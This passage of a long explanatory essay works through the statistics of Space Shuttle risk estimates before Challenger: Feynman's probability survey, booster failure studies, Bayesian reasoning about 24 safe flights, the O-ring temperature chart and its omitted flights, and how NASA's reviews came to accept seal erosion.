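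Feynman gave each person a piece of paper and asked for the probability that a flight would fail because of the engines. The three engineers used different technical terms, but all put it at about 1 in 200. Lovingood wrote "Cannot quantify" and described the studies and checks that determined reliability. Feynman told him he had "weaseled" and asked how confident he was. Lovingood said 100 percent, then "minus epsilon", a mathematician's term for a very small amount. Feynman asked what epsilon was, and Lovingood said 1 in 100,000.

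Asking for written answers was a good precaution because the engineers committed to their estimates before hearing their manager's. But there were only three engineers, and they worked with the same data and had just sat through the same two-hour session on the engine, so their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent estimates would be. Feynman's two accounts also differ slightly on the figure from Marshall's engineers, which is 1 in 300 in the appendix and 1 in 200 in the lecture.

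Lovingood at first declined to give a probability, in line with NASA's policy of avoiding them. Only when pressed did he give a number, the one already circulating at the agency. It is unclear whether he had ever thought about the engines in terms of probability. If this exchange is the source of management's engine estimate in the appendix, that estimate came from him alone.

The Marshall engineers were estimating only engine failures. Adding their figure to 1 in 100 for each of the two boosters gives about 1 in 40, without counting the tank, the heat shield or other parts. Some engine failures would have ended in a safe abort, so the chance of losing the vehicle would be somewhat lower. Even so, the "roughly 1 in 100" that Feynman attributed to working engineers was probably low by their own estimates.

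### The Teledyne study

Outside analysts had reached a similar figure in 1983, three years before the accident. Robert Weatherwax and William Colglazier wrote a study for the Air Force Weapons Laboratory through the contractor Teledyne Energy Systems. They reviewed the Wiggins study and, according to IEEE Spectrum, concluded that the low failure rates chosen by the study's overseers were arbitrary and had "no quantitative justification at all". Their reanalysis of the launch data suggested a booster failure rate of "around one-in-a-hundred".

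Other accounts of the same study give 1 in 35. The Harvard Crimson's *Mass. Rep. Demands Explanation on Booster*, relaying a Boston Globe report from February 1986, gives the study's estimate as one booster failure in every 35 Shuttle launches. Benjamin and colleagues also show the Weatherwax analysis at 1 in 35 on a chart of the probability of losing the crew.

The two figures probably describe the same result. A Shuttle launch uses two boosters, so 1 in 35 per launch means about 1 in 70 per booster, which an analyst could loosely call around 1 in 100. The per-booster figure is also slightly better than 1 in 59, the best historical rate in the Wiggins study, which suggests that Weatherwax and Colglazier made a modest allowance for the Shuttle being newer.

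| Basis of the estimate | One booster | Either booster, per flight |
|---|---|---|
| Ullian's count, all flights | 1 in 24 | 1 in 12 |
| Ullian's count, adjusted for mature rockets | 1 in 50 | 1 in 25 |
| The same, with special care | 1 in 100 | 1 in 50 |
| Historical rates in the Wiggins study | 1 in 59 to 1 in 34 | 1 in 30 to 1 in 17 |
| Teledyne study | About 1 in 70 | 1 in 35 |
| Nuclear safety review panel | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 500 |

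The same confusion of units affects the comparison with NASA. According to The Harvard Crimson, the Teledyne estimate was about ten times NASA's official one. That roughly fits the Wiggins study's estimate of 1 in 1,000 per booster, or 1 in 500 per launch, but it can't refer to a booster failure rate of 1 in 100,000. The article mentions a NASA estimate of 1 in 100,000, but for a breach of the material that held the plutonium on two planned missions.

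Edward Markey, a congressman from Massachusetts, wrote to NASA that if the Air Force figures were right, a catastrophic accident had been a virtual certainty. This overstates the risk, because at 1 in 35 per launch, the chance of at least one booster failure in 25 launches is about 52%. The chance reaches 94% after 100 launches, which would take a little over four years at the rate NASA was aiming for.

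### Whether uncrewed rockets were a fair comparison

NASA objected that all these counts came from the wrong rockets, mostly old or uncrewed ones. Any estimate from past frequencies depends on which cases the analyst counts, and here the choice made a large difference. Benjamin and colleagues count 390 failures in 4,378 launch attempts of every kind worldwide between 1957 and 1999, or 1 in 11. That rate would be a poor guide to a solid booster, because it includes failures of liquid-fuel engines, guidance and every other part of a rocket.

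Some evidence suggests that crewed vehicles are safer. The same paper fits curves to the risk of several launch vehicles over time. The Shuttle's curve starts at about 13%, and those of three uncrewed or older launchers start between 36% and 72%, so the Shuttle was roughly three to six times safer at the start. Part of that gap must come from two decades of progress in rocketry rather than from the extra care NASA took with a crew on board. The comparison is also uneven, because the Shuttle's curve comes from retrospective estimates and the others from actual failures. But even the full advantage is far smaller than the several-hundredfold or several-thousandfold correction that NASA's figures required.

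The paper also separates risks that engineers already understood from those that were unknown or underestimated. The understood risks fell much faster on the Shuttle than on the Soviet Molniya and Soyuz rockets, which the paper suggests was because the Shuttle carried people. The other risks fell at about the same rate on every vehicle, since engineers could remove a fault only after it appeared. Strict standards for crewed flight therefore helped least with unknown or underestimated risks, the kind that destroyed Challenger.

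The National Academies suggest that an analyst could make better use of the objection by starting from the historical rate, breaking it down by type of failure, and asking how the new design differs on each. For instance, the Shuttle's field joint resembled the one on the Titan III rocket. The Shuttle joint's second O-ring was a reason to expect fewer failures, but the geometry of its insulation was a reason to expect more.

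Other differences also counted against the Shuttle. NASA reused its booster segments, which went slightly out of round with each use, and the O-rings had to seal a joint that opened under pressure. Feynman reports that when Thiokol's engineers asked the rubber's manufacturer for advice, it told them that O-rings were not meant to be used that way. In its case to the nuclear safety panel, NASA relied on the differences that made the boosters look safer.

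The panel itself may have allowed too much for the Shuttle's improvements over earlier rockets. At its rate of 1 in 1,000, the 1,903 earlier launches its analysts had studied would have included about two failures, compared with 32 to 56 at the historical rates in the Wiggins study. Unless the panel's analysts studied a very different set of rockets, they had already made a large allowance for improvements before NASA called their estimate pessimistic.

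Challenger's right booster was the only one of the first 50 to fail. That matches the 1 in 50 failure rate of mature uncrewed rockets, although a single failure can't establish a rate. NASA redesigned the joint after the accident, and the next 220 boosters all worked. The chance of that would have been about 1% if each booster had a 1 in 50 risk of failure, and 11% if the risk was 1 in 100. A solid booster built for a crew could apparently do better than the historical record, as NASA had argued, but the evidence comes from boosters with the redesigned joint, not the one NASA was defending in 1985.

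## What 24 safe flights and the O-ring damage could show about the risk

Before Challenger's last launch, the Shuttle had flown 24 times without a loss. If each flight has the same failure probability *p*, the chance of 24 safe flights is (1 − *p*)²⁴. This is 99.98% at the managers' estimate of 1 in 100,000 and 79% at the working engineers' estimate of 1 in 100. A clean record was likely under either estimate, so it was almost no help in choosing between them.

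The 24 safe flights were better evidence against a very high risk of failure. If Hamlin's retrospective estimate of 1 in 10 per flight is right, the Shuttle had only an 8% chance of completing them all safely.

### How low a risk 24 flights can demonstrate

Statisticians often summarise a record with no failures by its 95% upper bound, the risk per flight at which such a record would have had only a 5% chance. For the Shuttle's 24 safe flights, solving (1 − *p*)²⁴ = 0.05 gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/24), or 11.7%. A quicker method is the rule of three, which approximates the bound as 3 divided by the number of flights. It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and, for small risks, the logarithm of 1 − *p* is about −*p*. For 24 flights, it gives 12.5%, or 1 in 8.

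In January 1986, the flight record alone could not rule out a risk of 1 in 9 per flight. Feynman wrote that a string of perfect flights shows only that the risk is probably less than one divided by the number of flights. This is a looser standard, because a vehicle with a risk of exactly 1 in 24 would still have a 36% chance of 24 safe flights.

Counting joints instead of flights doesn't lower the upper bound on the risk per flight. Each flight used six field joints, so 24 flights amounted to 144 successes, and by the rule of three, the upper bound on one joint's failure probability is about 2.08%. A flight needs all six joints to hold, so its bound is six times that, or 12.5%, the same as from counting flights.

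NASA would have needed about 300,000 flights without a loss to bring the upper bound down to 1 in 100,000. At its target of 24 flights a year, that would have taken 12,500 years. Even if the managers' figure had been exactly right, the Shuttle would have had only a 5% chance of flying that many times without a loss, so it would have had to be considerably safer to be likely to do so. Far fewer flights could refute the figure, because if it had been right, the chance of any loss in the first 25 flights would have been 1 in 4,000.

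Laplace's rule of succession is one way to get a best estimate, rather than an upper bound, from a record with no losses. It gives the chance of a loss on the next flight as (losses + 1) / (flights + 2). This is 1 in 26 after 24 safe flights, and 2 in 27, or about 1 in 14, after the loss on the 25th.

The rule follows from assuming, before the first flight, that every failure probability from 0 to 1 is equally likely. That implies a 50% chance of losing the first Shuttle, which nobody believed, so 1 in 26 is probably higher than a sensible person's estimate should have been in 1986. An analyst who instead treated the history of rockets as equivalent to 25 earlier flights with one loss would have put the risk at 1 in 25 before the first launch and 1 in 49 after 24 safe flights. The estimate depends heavily on the starting assumption because 24 flights provide so little information.

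### What the flights should have done to people's beliefs

Bayes' theorem shows how the conclusion depends on the starting beliefs. One lists the possible risks and gives each a prior probability, which is how strongly one believes in it beforehand. One then multiplies each prior by the chance of the observed flight record if that risk were the true one, and rescales the results to add up to 100%. Suppose someone in 1981 thought the three risks below equally likely.

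| Failure probability | Before the first flight | After 24 safe flights | After the loss on flight 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 33% | 54% | 0.06% |
| 1 in 100 | 33% | 42% | 50% |
| 1 in 10 | 33% | 4% | 50% |

The 24 safe flights make the managers' figure more credible, but mainly relative to 1 in 10. Relative to 1 in 100, it becomes only about 1.27 times as credible. A tenfold increase would take about 230 safe flights, nearly a decade at NASA's target rate.

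A single loss then almost rules out 1 in 100,000. This doesn't depend much on the equal priors. Someone who began 99% sure of 1 in 100,000 and 1% sure of 1 in 100 should have been 89% sure of 1 in 100 after the accident.

But even with the loss included, the flight record doesn't show whether the risk was 1 in 100 or 1 in 10. The 24 safe flights were about ten times as likely at a risk of 1 in 100 as at 1 in 10, and the loss was ten times as likely at 1 in 10, so the two cancel out. A risk of 1 in 25 fits the full record best, but less than twice as well as either of the others. Any case for 1 in 10 therefore needs evidence other than the flight count.

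Three possible risks are too few for a real analysis. The National Academies' *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, an appendix to the post-accident review of NASA's methods, recommends drawing a curve over the whole range of possible loss rates, on a scale where each step is a factor of ten. The narrower the curve, the better analysts know the rate. They use Bayes' theorem to update the curve with new evidence, which the appendix suggests helps curb wishful thinking.

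Suppose an analyst spreads belief evenly on that scale, with 25% in each tenfold band from 1 in 100,000 up to 1 in 10. After 24 safe flights, the probability of the band between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10 falls to 13%, and each of the other three rises to between 27% and 30%. Anyone who was confident after the flights that the risk was below 1 in 10,000 must therefore have had most of that confidence before them.

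The same appendix distinguishes "psychological" confidence, which comes from believing that one is highly competent, from "engineering" confidence, which has to follow from the evidence by strict rules. On this arithmetic, two dozen safe landings should have added little to engineering confidence, though they can greatly increase psychological confidence.

### Russian roulette

Feynman objected to NASA's use of past success by comparing it to Russian roulette, in which a safe first shot is "little comfort for the next." Whether that is true depends on what the player knows about the gun.

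If a Russian roulette player knows that one of the six chambers holds a bullet, and spins the cylinder before each shot, the risk is 1 in 6 every time and the player learns nothing about it by surviving. (Without a new spin, the risk on the second shot rises to 1 in 5, because one empty chamber has been used up.) But NASA didn't know the odds. Suppose instead that the revolver is equally likely to be empty or to hold one bullet. The risk on the first shot is then 1 in 12, or 8.3%. Surviving it is slight evidence that the revolver is empty, so after a new spin the risk falls to 7.6%.

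After surviving 24 trigger pulls with a gun of this kind, the player could be almost 99% sure that it was empty. If the gun had 100 chambers, which is closer to what the engineers believed about the Shuttle, 24 survivals would lower the chance that it was loaded only from 50% to 44%.

So the managers could reasonably take some comfort from the record, and the comparison is slightly unfair to them if read as a claim that success is never evidence. But Feynman's main point was about flights that succeeded despite O-ring damage. He argued that erosion and blow-by were warnings, because the design did not allow for them and nobody fully understood their causes.

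A warning sign can easily outweigh 24 safe flights as evidence. The flights favour a risk of 1 in 100,000 over 1 in 100 by a factor of only 1.27, so any sign that is 1.27 times as likely at the higher risk would offset that evidence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that unexplained seal damage had a 10% chance of appearing in 24 flights if the risk was 1 in 100,000, and a 50% chance at either of the higher risks. In the example with three equal priors, the 24 safe flights reduce the estimated risk of the next flight from 1 in 27 to 1 in 118. The damage then raises it to 1 in 67, and the probability that the managers' figure is correct falls from 54% to 19%.

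How much the damage should raise the estimate depends on how surprising it was, and by 1985 some of it was very surprising. On flight 51-B that April, a primary (first) O-ring in a nozzle joint, where the nozzle meets the booster, eroded by 0.171 inches. NASA's model had predicted a maximum of 0.090 inches. According to testimony to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, the model assumed that the ring would seal, but this one never did. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, testified that a low-pressure leak check could have missed a faulty seal there and that NASA had since raised the pressure. Such an explanation is a legitimate reason to discount a warning if it is correct.

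The opposite reading of the damage also has some support. Flights before the Challenger accident had landed safely even though some rings had burned, and in several joints the secondary ring had held after gas passed the primary. According to the National Academies, NASA's management and Thiokol cited such flights as evidence that the joint had a working backup. But these flights are evidence only about how often the backup works, and there were few cases to judge by.

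### Estimating a failure from near misses

An analyst can use near misses to estimate the risk of an accident that has not happened yet, because several things usually have to go wrong in sequence and the early steps happen often enough for analysts to count them. Paté-Cornell and Dillon report that the risk analyst Stanley Kaplan showed that a Bayesian analysis of the Shuttle's near misses before Challenger could have indicated a much higher failure probability than NASA's. They quote no figure from his work.

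The National Academies' review contains a worked example for the field joints. Its data cover 23 of the 24 flights, because the boosters from the fourth sank at sea. With six field joints on each flight, there were 138 primary rings to examine. The example follows one path to disaster in four steps:

1. Hot gas erodes the primary ring. This happened to 7 of the 138.
2. Gas also gets past it. Counting the nozzle joints as well, this happened in 7 of 24 eroded rings, or 29%.
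3. The gas damages the secondary ring, as it did in 2 of those 7 cases, also 29%.
4. The damaged secondary ring fails. This had never happened.

The first three steps together imply damage to a field joint's secondary ring about once every 39 flights. There are no failures to count for the fourth step, so the review leaves its probability open and uses 25% as an example. Laplace's rule happens to give the same figure for two damaged rings that both held. At 25%, field-joint failures alone would destroy a Shuttle about once every 160 flights on average.

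That 25% could easily be wrong. Two successes and no failures put the 95% upper bound on the failure probability at 78% and set no lower limit. For the risk from the field joints alone to be as low as 1 in 100,000, however, a damaged secondary ring would have to fail only about once in 2,500 times. According to the review, NASA had nothing like a thousand successes to support such confidence. Its engineers also had reasons to doubt the secondary ring, which might not keep up as the joint opened.

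The damage data undermined another reason for confidence, the assumption that one fault doesn't make the next more likely. Gas got past the primary ring in 1.5% of the field joints where the ring had not eroded and in 29% of those where it had. If the two faults had been independent, they would have occurred together in about 1 joint in 700, but they occurred together in 2 of 138, ten times as often.

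This method looks easier in hindsight than it was. The Idaho National Laboratory's *Learning from Trending, Precursor Analysis, and System Failures* observes that people looking back from an accident can sometimes find earlier events that signalled it, though nobody recognised them as signals at the time. In 1985 the O-rings were one of many problems, and an analyst would also have had to estimate the risk from the others, such as cracked turbine blades in the main engines.

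This is a reason to count every kind of near miss, and NASA later developed a process for doing so. *Development of NASA's Accident Precursor Analysis Process*, by Maggio, Groen, Hamlin and colleagues, describes it as a bridge between risk models, which often rely on historical or generic failure rates, and anomalies, which show what is going wrong in a particular system. The hindsight objection has less force for Challenger's last launch, because NASA and Thiokol were specifically discussing the O-rings the night before.

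### The flights missing from the chart

The forecast for the morning of the launch was 31 degrees Fahrenheit. People at Thiokol, Marshall and the Kennedy launch site spent three hours on the telephone discussing whether cold would affect the O-rings. One chart played an important part in the discussion, according to the statisticians Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley, who analysed the data in *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle* (1989). Cherry's *Challenger*, a University of Waterloo teaching handout, reprints their introduction with the chart.

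The plot showed the number of damaged field-joint O-rings against joint temperature for seven flights, each with at least one damaged ring. The coldest flight, at 53 degrees, had three damaged rings. The warmest, at 75 degrees, had two, and the other five had one each. The points formed a rough U, and the participants concluded that past flights offered no evidence of a temperature effect.

The chart's makers had left out the 16 flights without damage because they mistakenly thought these flights contributed no information about temperature. Finding out whether cold makes damage more likely requires comparing the share of flights with damage at different temperatures, which is impossible without the undamaged flights. A chart of damaged flights can show only whether the cold ones had more damaged rings than the warm ones.

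| Joint temperature | Flights | Flights with field-joint damage |
|---|---|---|
| 53 to 63°F | 4 | 4 |
| 66 to 81°F | 19 | 3 |

The four coldest flights all had O-ring damage, compared with 3 of the other 19. If damage had struck seven of the 23 flights at random, the chance that all four of the coldest would be among them is 1 in 253. This slightly overstates the evidence, because the dividing line between cold and warm flights was chosen after looking at the data. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident printed one chart with the undamaged flights and one without them, and concluded that a careful analysis would have revealed the connection between damage and cold.

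The flights without O-ring damage were thus far more informative about the effect of temperature than about the Shuttle's overall risk. NASA had used them to judge the overall risk, as part of its record of success, but the chart used to assess the effect of temperature omitted them.

Cherry wonders what would have happened if only one ring, instead of two, had been damaged on the flight at 75 degrees. The right-hand side of the U would have disappeared, and the participants might have reached the right conclusion even though they were using the wrong chart.

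The U also depended on what counted as damage. On the 75-degree flight, gas had got past two primary rings without eroding either, so a chart of erosion alone would have left that flight out. For the remaining six flights, it would have shown two eroded rings at 53 degrees and one on each of the warmer flights. But there was good reason to include this blow-by, since it means that a seal has leaked. The 75-degree flight was evidence that the joint could leak in warm weather, and omitting it makes the effect of cold look clearer than it was.

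### Predicting a launch at 31 degrees

NASA needed to know how dangerous a launch at 31 degrees would be, not just that cold mattered. Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley later estimated the risk using only data available the night before the launch. They concluded that the chance of a catastrophic field-joint failure at 31 degrees was at least 13%, and that waiting until 60 degrees would have reduced it to about 2%.

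Their method was logistic regression, which fits a curve for the probability of an event that either happens or doesn't. Here the event was erosion of one primary ring. The National Academies used the same kind of curve in their example, and for the leak-check pressure in use by 1986 they obtained

ln[*p* / (1 − *p*)] = 8.3 − 0.17*t*,

where *p* is the probability that a given ring erodes and *t* is the joint's temperature in degrees Fahrenheit. The quantity in brackets is the odds of erosion, and each drop of ten degrees multiplies them by about 5.5. The formula gives a 1% chance of erosion per ring at 75 degrees, 13% at 60, 33% at 53 and 95% at 31. The 90% confidence interval for the temperature effect excluded zero, whereas the leak-check pressure had no detectable effect on field-joint erosion.

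Combining these probabilities with those for the other three steps, including the assumed 25% for the last, gives an 11% chance of a field-joint failure at 31 degrees and 1.6% at 60. Dalal and his co-authors got similar results, 13% and 2%. The agreement confirms the arithmetic but isn't independent evidence for the estimates, because both analyses fit the same type of curve to the same flights.

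The review presents its example only as an illustration of a process. It gives a 90% interval of 1.0% to 11.8% for the chance of failure at 31 degrees, using the same assumed 25%. The upper end may be too low, because the review's own central rates give 11.3%.

The larger difficulty is that NASA had never flown with the joints colder than 53 degrees, so the curve had to extend 22 degrees beyond the data. Maranzano and Krzysztofowicz (2008), in *Bayesian Reanalysis of the Challenger O-Ring Data*, call this extrapolation the crux of the problem and argue that logistic regression is inherently unsuited to it. They propose asking experts how strong the temperature effect might be below 53 degrees, calculating a probability of damage for each possible strength, and letting the decision maker choose among the results or take a lower bound.

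The statistician Michael Lavine had raised a similar objection in 1991. He dropped the logistic curve and assumed little more than that the joints were independent and that cold never makes erosion less likely. On those assumptions, the data showed only that the chance of erosion at 31 degrees was between 33% and 100%. The lower limit is the rate on the 53-degree flight, where two of the six primary rings eroded.

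Draper (1995), in *Assessment and Propagation of Model Uncertainty*, measured how much the choice of curve mattered. He gave six models equal prior probability. Three used temperature alone with differently shaped curves, one added the leak-check pressure, one let the strength of the temperature effect vary with temperature, and one had no temperature effect. The five with a temperature effect all fit the observed flights well, which covered 53 to 81 degrees, but their average predictions for erosion at 31 degrees ranged from 54% to 97%.

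The data reduced the probability of the model without a temperature effect from 17% to 0.5%. When Draper combined all six models, the average chance of erosion at 31 degrees was 88%, the same as Dalal and his co-authors had found, but the 90% interval widened from 50–100% to 33–100%. He calculated that the combined result contained about as much information as examining one joint at 31 degrees, while the original analysis had implied about three joints.

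Repeating the same steps with different erosion rates shows that the disagreement matters less for the launch decision than these ranges might suggest.

| Assumption about erosion at 31°F | Chance per primary ring | Chance of a field-joint failure |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the average of all 23 flights | 5% | 0.6%, or 1 in 160 |
| Same as on the 53°F flight | 33% | 4%, or 1 in 24 |
| Logistic curve extended to 31°F | 95% | 11%, or 1 in 9 |

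All three rows use a one-in-four chance that a damaged secondary ring fails, and they apply the effect of cold only to the first step. The lower two rows probably understate the risk, because cold also stiffens the secondary ring, as Thiokol's engineers had warned the night before the launch. Someone who rejected any temperature effect would still have had to accept a risk hundreds of times higher than 1 in 100,000, unless they had good evidence that the secondary ring was much more reliable.

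Draper also found that allowing for more uncertainty strengthened the case against launching, because it lowered the probability that the risk of disaster was acceptably small. Some of the people on the call had decided against launching without a regression. They wanted to wait until the temperature rose above 53 degrees, because no Shuttle had flown in colder weather and the flight at 53 had the most damaged rings. By the arithmetic above, even a launch at 53 degrees would have carried a 4% risk from the field joints alone, four times the engineers' figure for the whole Shuttle.

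## How NASA came to treat damage on successful flights as acceptable

Neither NASA nor Thiokol expected hot gas to touch the O-rings. By January 1986, however, engineers had found erosion, blow-by or heat damage on rings from 14 of the 23 flights whose boosters they could inspect. That count, from a table by the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, includes both the field joints and the nozzle joints. The certificate of flight readiness that Thiokol signed that month for Challenger's boosters didn't mention the O-rings.

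Every flight had to pass a Flight Readiness Review, a series of meetings that started with the contractors, moved up through the project managers at Marshall and the programme manager at Johnson, and ended at NASA headquarters about two weeks before launch. If the lower levels judged a problem acceptable, they could reduce it to a line on a chart, or leave it out, before the review reached headquarters.

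### Objections before the first flight

Some of Marshall's engineers had rejected the joint's design long before it flew. In a 1977 pressure test, the joint opened when Thiokol had predicted it would close. Leon Ray, a Marshall engineer, wrote that leaving the design unchanged was "unacceptable". A second memo, in January 1979, called Thiokol's position on the joint "completely unacceptable". Thiokol disputed the measurements, and NASA kept the design.

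In 1980 NASA ranked the booster joint Criticality 1R, meaning that its failure could be fatal but that it had a backup. NASA acknowledged in the same entry that nobody could verify the backup once the motor passed about 40% of its maximum pressure. In December 1982 Marshall changed the ranking to Criticality 1, which meant that the joint had no backup. NASA's rules required such a system to survive one failure, so the joint now needed a waiver to fly. Headquarters official Michael Weeks signed one in March 1983 and later said that people in the programme had considered the boosters "one of the least worrisome things".

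Milton Silveira, the chief engineer who defended the 1 in 100,000 estimate before Congress, told investigators that he hadn't known about this change, so his confidence in the boosters rested partly on a backup that Marshall had officially stopped relying on. He said he would have insisted on a new design if he had known.

Marshall's managers still expected the second ring to work in most cases. Judson Lovingood, the manager who later gave Feynman an estimate of 1 in 100,000 for engine failure, thought the backup would be lost only if the parts' dimensions happened to combine badly and the first ring failed after the joint had opened. The official classification did not include this qualification.

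### From the first erosion to a permitted depth

Inspectors found the first eroded O-ring after the second flight, STS-2, in November 1981. Hot gas had burned 0.053 inches into a primary O-ring in a field joint, the deepest erosion found in a field joint before the Challenger accident. The next Flight Readiness Review didn't discuss it, and Marshall didn't enter it in its problem-tracking system.

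The reviews began to address erosion after flight 41-B in February 1984, which damaged one ring in a field joint and another in a nozzle joint. Thiokol believed that gas was passing through small holes in the putty and striking the rings as a narrow jet. It calculated that such a jet could burn away at most 0.090 inches of a ring. In the laboratory, a ring with 0.095 inches removed had sealed at 3,000 pounds per square inch, about three times the pressure in a burning motor. Marshall concluded that the damage was no reason to delay launches, and in March headquarters agreed to fly despite the possibility of some erosion.

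The 0.090-inch figure was based on the argument that the jet would stop, and the burning with it, once gas had filled the space beyond the putty. This was true only if the ring had sealed. If it hadn't, gas would keep flowing into the space behind the ring and could burn away more rubber.

Keith Coates, an engineer at Marshall, complained that Thiokol had not shown how well an eroded ring would seal and called its plan for solving the problem "very weak". In April 1984, headquarters asked for a formal review of the joints. Thiokol sent a plan in May but didn't deliver its final answer until August 1985.

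NASA's leak test may have worsened the erosion. Crews pumped gas into the space between the two rings to check that they held pressure, but the putty could hide a leaking ring. NASA therefore raised the test pressure in steps from 50 to 200 pounds per square inch, which made the test more reliable but blew more holes in the putty. The share of flights with damaged nozzle rings rose from 12% at the lowest pressure to 56% and then 88% as the pressure increased.

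The evidence that higher leak-test pressure increased damage is weaker for the field joints. The Commission wrote that more than half of the flights had field-joint damage after the pressure was raised to 200 psi, but its table lists damage on 6 of 15 flights, compared with 1 of 8 before. If the seven damaged flights had been distributed at random, at least six would have come after the change about 19% of the time. Still, the holes in the putty gave managers a familiar explanation for the erosion, and they could treat each new case as another example of the same problem.

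### Soot behind the ring

Flight 51-C in January 1985 was harder to explain this way. Its joints were at 53 degrees Fahrenheit, the coldest so far, and gas got past the primary rings in two field joints. Heat also reached a secondary ring for the first time. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer who worked on the seals, found the grease between the rings blackened like coal. In this kind of damage, the ring erodes before it has finished sealing the gap.

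Thiokol told Marshall that cold had made the blow-by more likely and that the next flight could behave the same way. It called the condition undesirable but acceptable. Marshall's project office was given an 18-page briefing that mentioned temperature, but headquarters saw only one chart, which omitted temperature and listed the risk as acceptable because of "limited exposure and redundancy".

Thiokol then tested how well the rubber could follow the metal as a joint opened. At 100 degrees the ring stayed in contact. At 75 degrees it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50 degrees it had still not regained contact when the engineers ended the test after ten minutes. A real joint opened almost fully in 0.6 seconds, so even on a warm day the second ring might not seal the joint if the first failed late.

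In June 1985 engineers took apart the nozzle joint from flight 51-B and found that its primary O-ring had eroded by 0.171 inches and never sealed. The secondary O-ring had held but had eroded by 0.032 inches. The Online Ethics Center's *Early Evidence of a Temperature Effect*, a first-person account of the inspection, describes erosion of the primary ring in three places along 1.3 inches, whereas Mulloy, Marshall's booster manager, remembered it going all the way around. On July 31 Boisjoly warned Thiokol's vice president for engineering that if the same thing happened in a field joint, whether the joint held would be a "jump ball".

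Mulloy responded with a launch constraint, a formal requirement that the project, before each launch, either resolve the problem or explain why it was safe to fly. He then waived it for six flights in a row. Headquarters was told that a faulty leak test explained the damage, but not that Thiokol had by then lowered its predicted maximum erosion to 0.070 inches. The actual erosion was 2.4 times that maximum.

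| Flight | What inspectors found | Why the reviews let the next flights go |
|---|---|---|
| STS-2, November 1981 | 0.053 inches of erosion in a field joint | Not discussed |
| 41-B, February 1984 | Erosion in a field joint and a nozzle joint | At most 0.090 inches could burn away, and a ring missing 0.095 had sealed |
| 51-C, January 1985 | Gas past two primary field-joint rings, and heat on a secondary ring | Short exposure, and a second ring |
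| 51-B, April 1985 | A nozzle ring that never sealed, and erosion of its backup | A poor leak test, since improved |
| 61-A, October 1985 | Gas past two primary field-joint rings at 75°F | Not discussed at headquarters |

In 1983, Thiokol cited a ring that had sealed with 0.125 inches missing. The reviews later used a lower figure, 0.095 inches, so the accepted depth of erosion did not rise steadily. The larger change was in what counted as safe. At first, no hot gas was supposed to reach the rings. Later, erosion was acceptable as long as the primary ring sealed, and eventually gas could pass the primary ring as long as the secondary ring stopped it.

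Thiokol and Marshall briefed headquarters on the whole history in August 1985. In their recommendations, they called the lack of a good secondary seal in the field joint "most critical" but also said it was safe to keep flying. Feynman later noticed the contradiction. He asked what analysis supported the claim that it was safe to fly, and learned that it was a computer model of how the rubber burned.

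In October, Robert Ebeling, who managed the motor's ignition system at Thiokol, began a report on the effort to fix the seals with the word "HELP!" Two months later, Marshall asked Thiokol to close long-standing problems, and Thiokol proposed closing the O-ring problem although it had no fix. Brian Russell, the engineer who wrote the request, gave 17 reasons for it. When the Commission's chairman asked why he had wanted to close an unsolved problem, Russell said he had been asked to do it.

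Mulloy testified that he had rejected Thiokol's request to close the problem but that staff had wrongly marked it as closed, so nobody raised the constraint at Challenger's review. The dates don't fully support this, because the entry calling the problem closed is from January 23, eight days after the headquarters review, although an earlier entry recorded Thiokol's request.

### The safety factor of three

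By the eve of the launch, the argument for flying with eroded rings had come to rest on a "safety factor of three", the claim that a ring could lose about three times as much rubber as in the previous worst case and still seal. The size of this margin depended heavily on which numbers one compared.

| Erosion | Depth removed from a ring that still sealed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Deepest in a field joint, 0.053 inches | 0.125 inches | 2.4 |
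| Predicted maximum, 0.090 inches | 0.125 inches | 1.4 |
| Predicted maximum, 0.090 inches | 0.095 inches, the figure used in 1984 | 1.06 |
| Deepest in a nozzle joint, 0.171 inches | 0.125 inches | 0.7 |

None of these ratios reaches three. Feynman traced the claimed safety factor of three to flight 51-C, where erosion went a third of the way to the ring's centre, while in tests a ring had failed only when cut all the way to the centre. That comparison leaves out the deeper erosion on STS-2 and in the nozzle joint. The tests on damaged rings were also done at ordinary temperatures, according to Mulloy's testimony to the Presidential Commission, so they couldn't show how much erosion a cold ring would tolerate.

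Feynman objected to applying a safety factor to O-ring erosion, whatever the numbers. Engineers build a bridge to carry more than its expected load in case the load is heavier or the material weaker than they think. If a beam cracks a third of the way through under the expected load, the design has failed, and the bridge doesn't have a safety factor of three just because it is still standing. The O-rings were not designed to erode, so any erosion meant that engineers didn't understand the joint well enough to predict how deep the next burn would be.

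NASA could reply that the O-rings had sealed even with a third of their radius eroded, and that a tested safety margin has some value regardless of what the designer intended. This is true if something limits the damage to what engineers have already seen, so the argument depends on the model that predicted the erosion.

The first part of the model, which estimated how much heat the gas jet delivered to the rubber, used reasonable physics. The second part converted heat into depth with a formula fitted to data on a similar material:

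erosion depth = constant × (heat)^0.58.

Under this formula, doubling the heat increases the erosion by only about half, and tripling the erosion takes between six and seven times the heat. Anyone who trusted the formula would have thought a much deeper burn very unlikely. But the measured erosion was sometimes twice what the formula predicted and sometimes half, so a burn twice as deep as predicted would have been unsurprising. Twice the predicted maximum of 0.090 inches is 0.180 inches, well past the 0.125 inches that a ring had survived in tests. The strength of the jet was also unpredictable because it depended on the holes in the putty.

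### The night before the launch

In the January 27 telephone conference about the cold, Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, recommended not launching until the O-rings were at least 53 degrees. Boisjoly explained that cold rings would seal more slowly. When someone asked him to quantify his concern, he said he had no data to do so, but that the cold was "away from goodness".

Others on the call pointed out that gas had also passed the rings on a flight at 75 degrees. Mulloy said that nothing in the presentation changed the existing case for flying with one dependable ring. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said he was appalled by the recommendation but wouldn't launch against Thiokol's advice.

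Mulloy also objected to what he saw as a new launch rule, proposed on the eve of a launch when 24 flights had already succeeded under the existing rules. He acknowledged that he may have asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April to launch.

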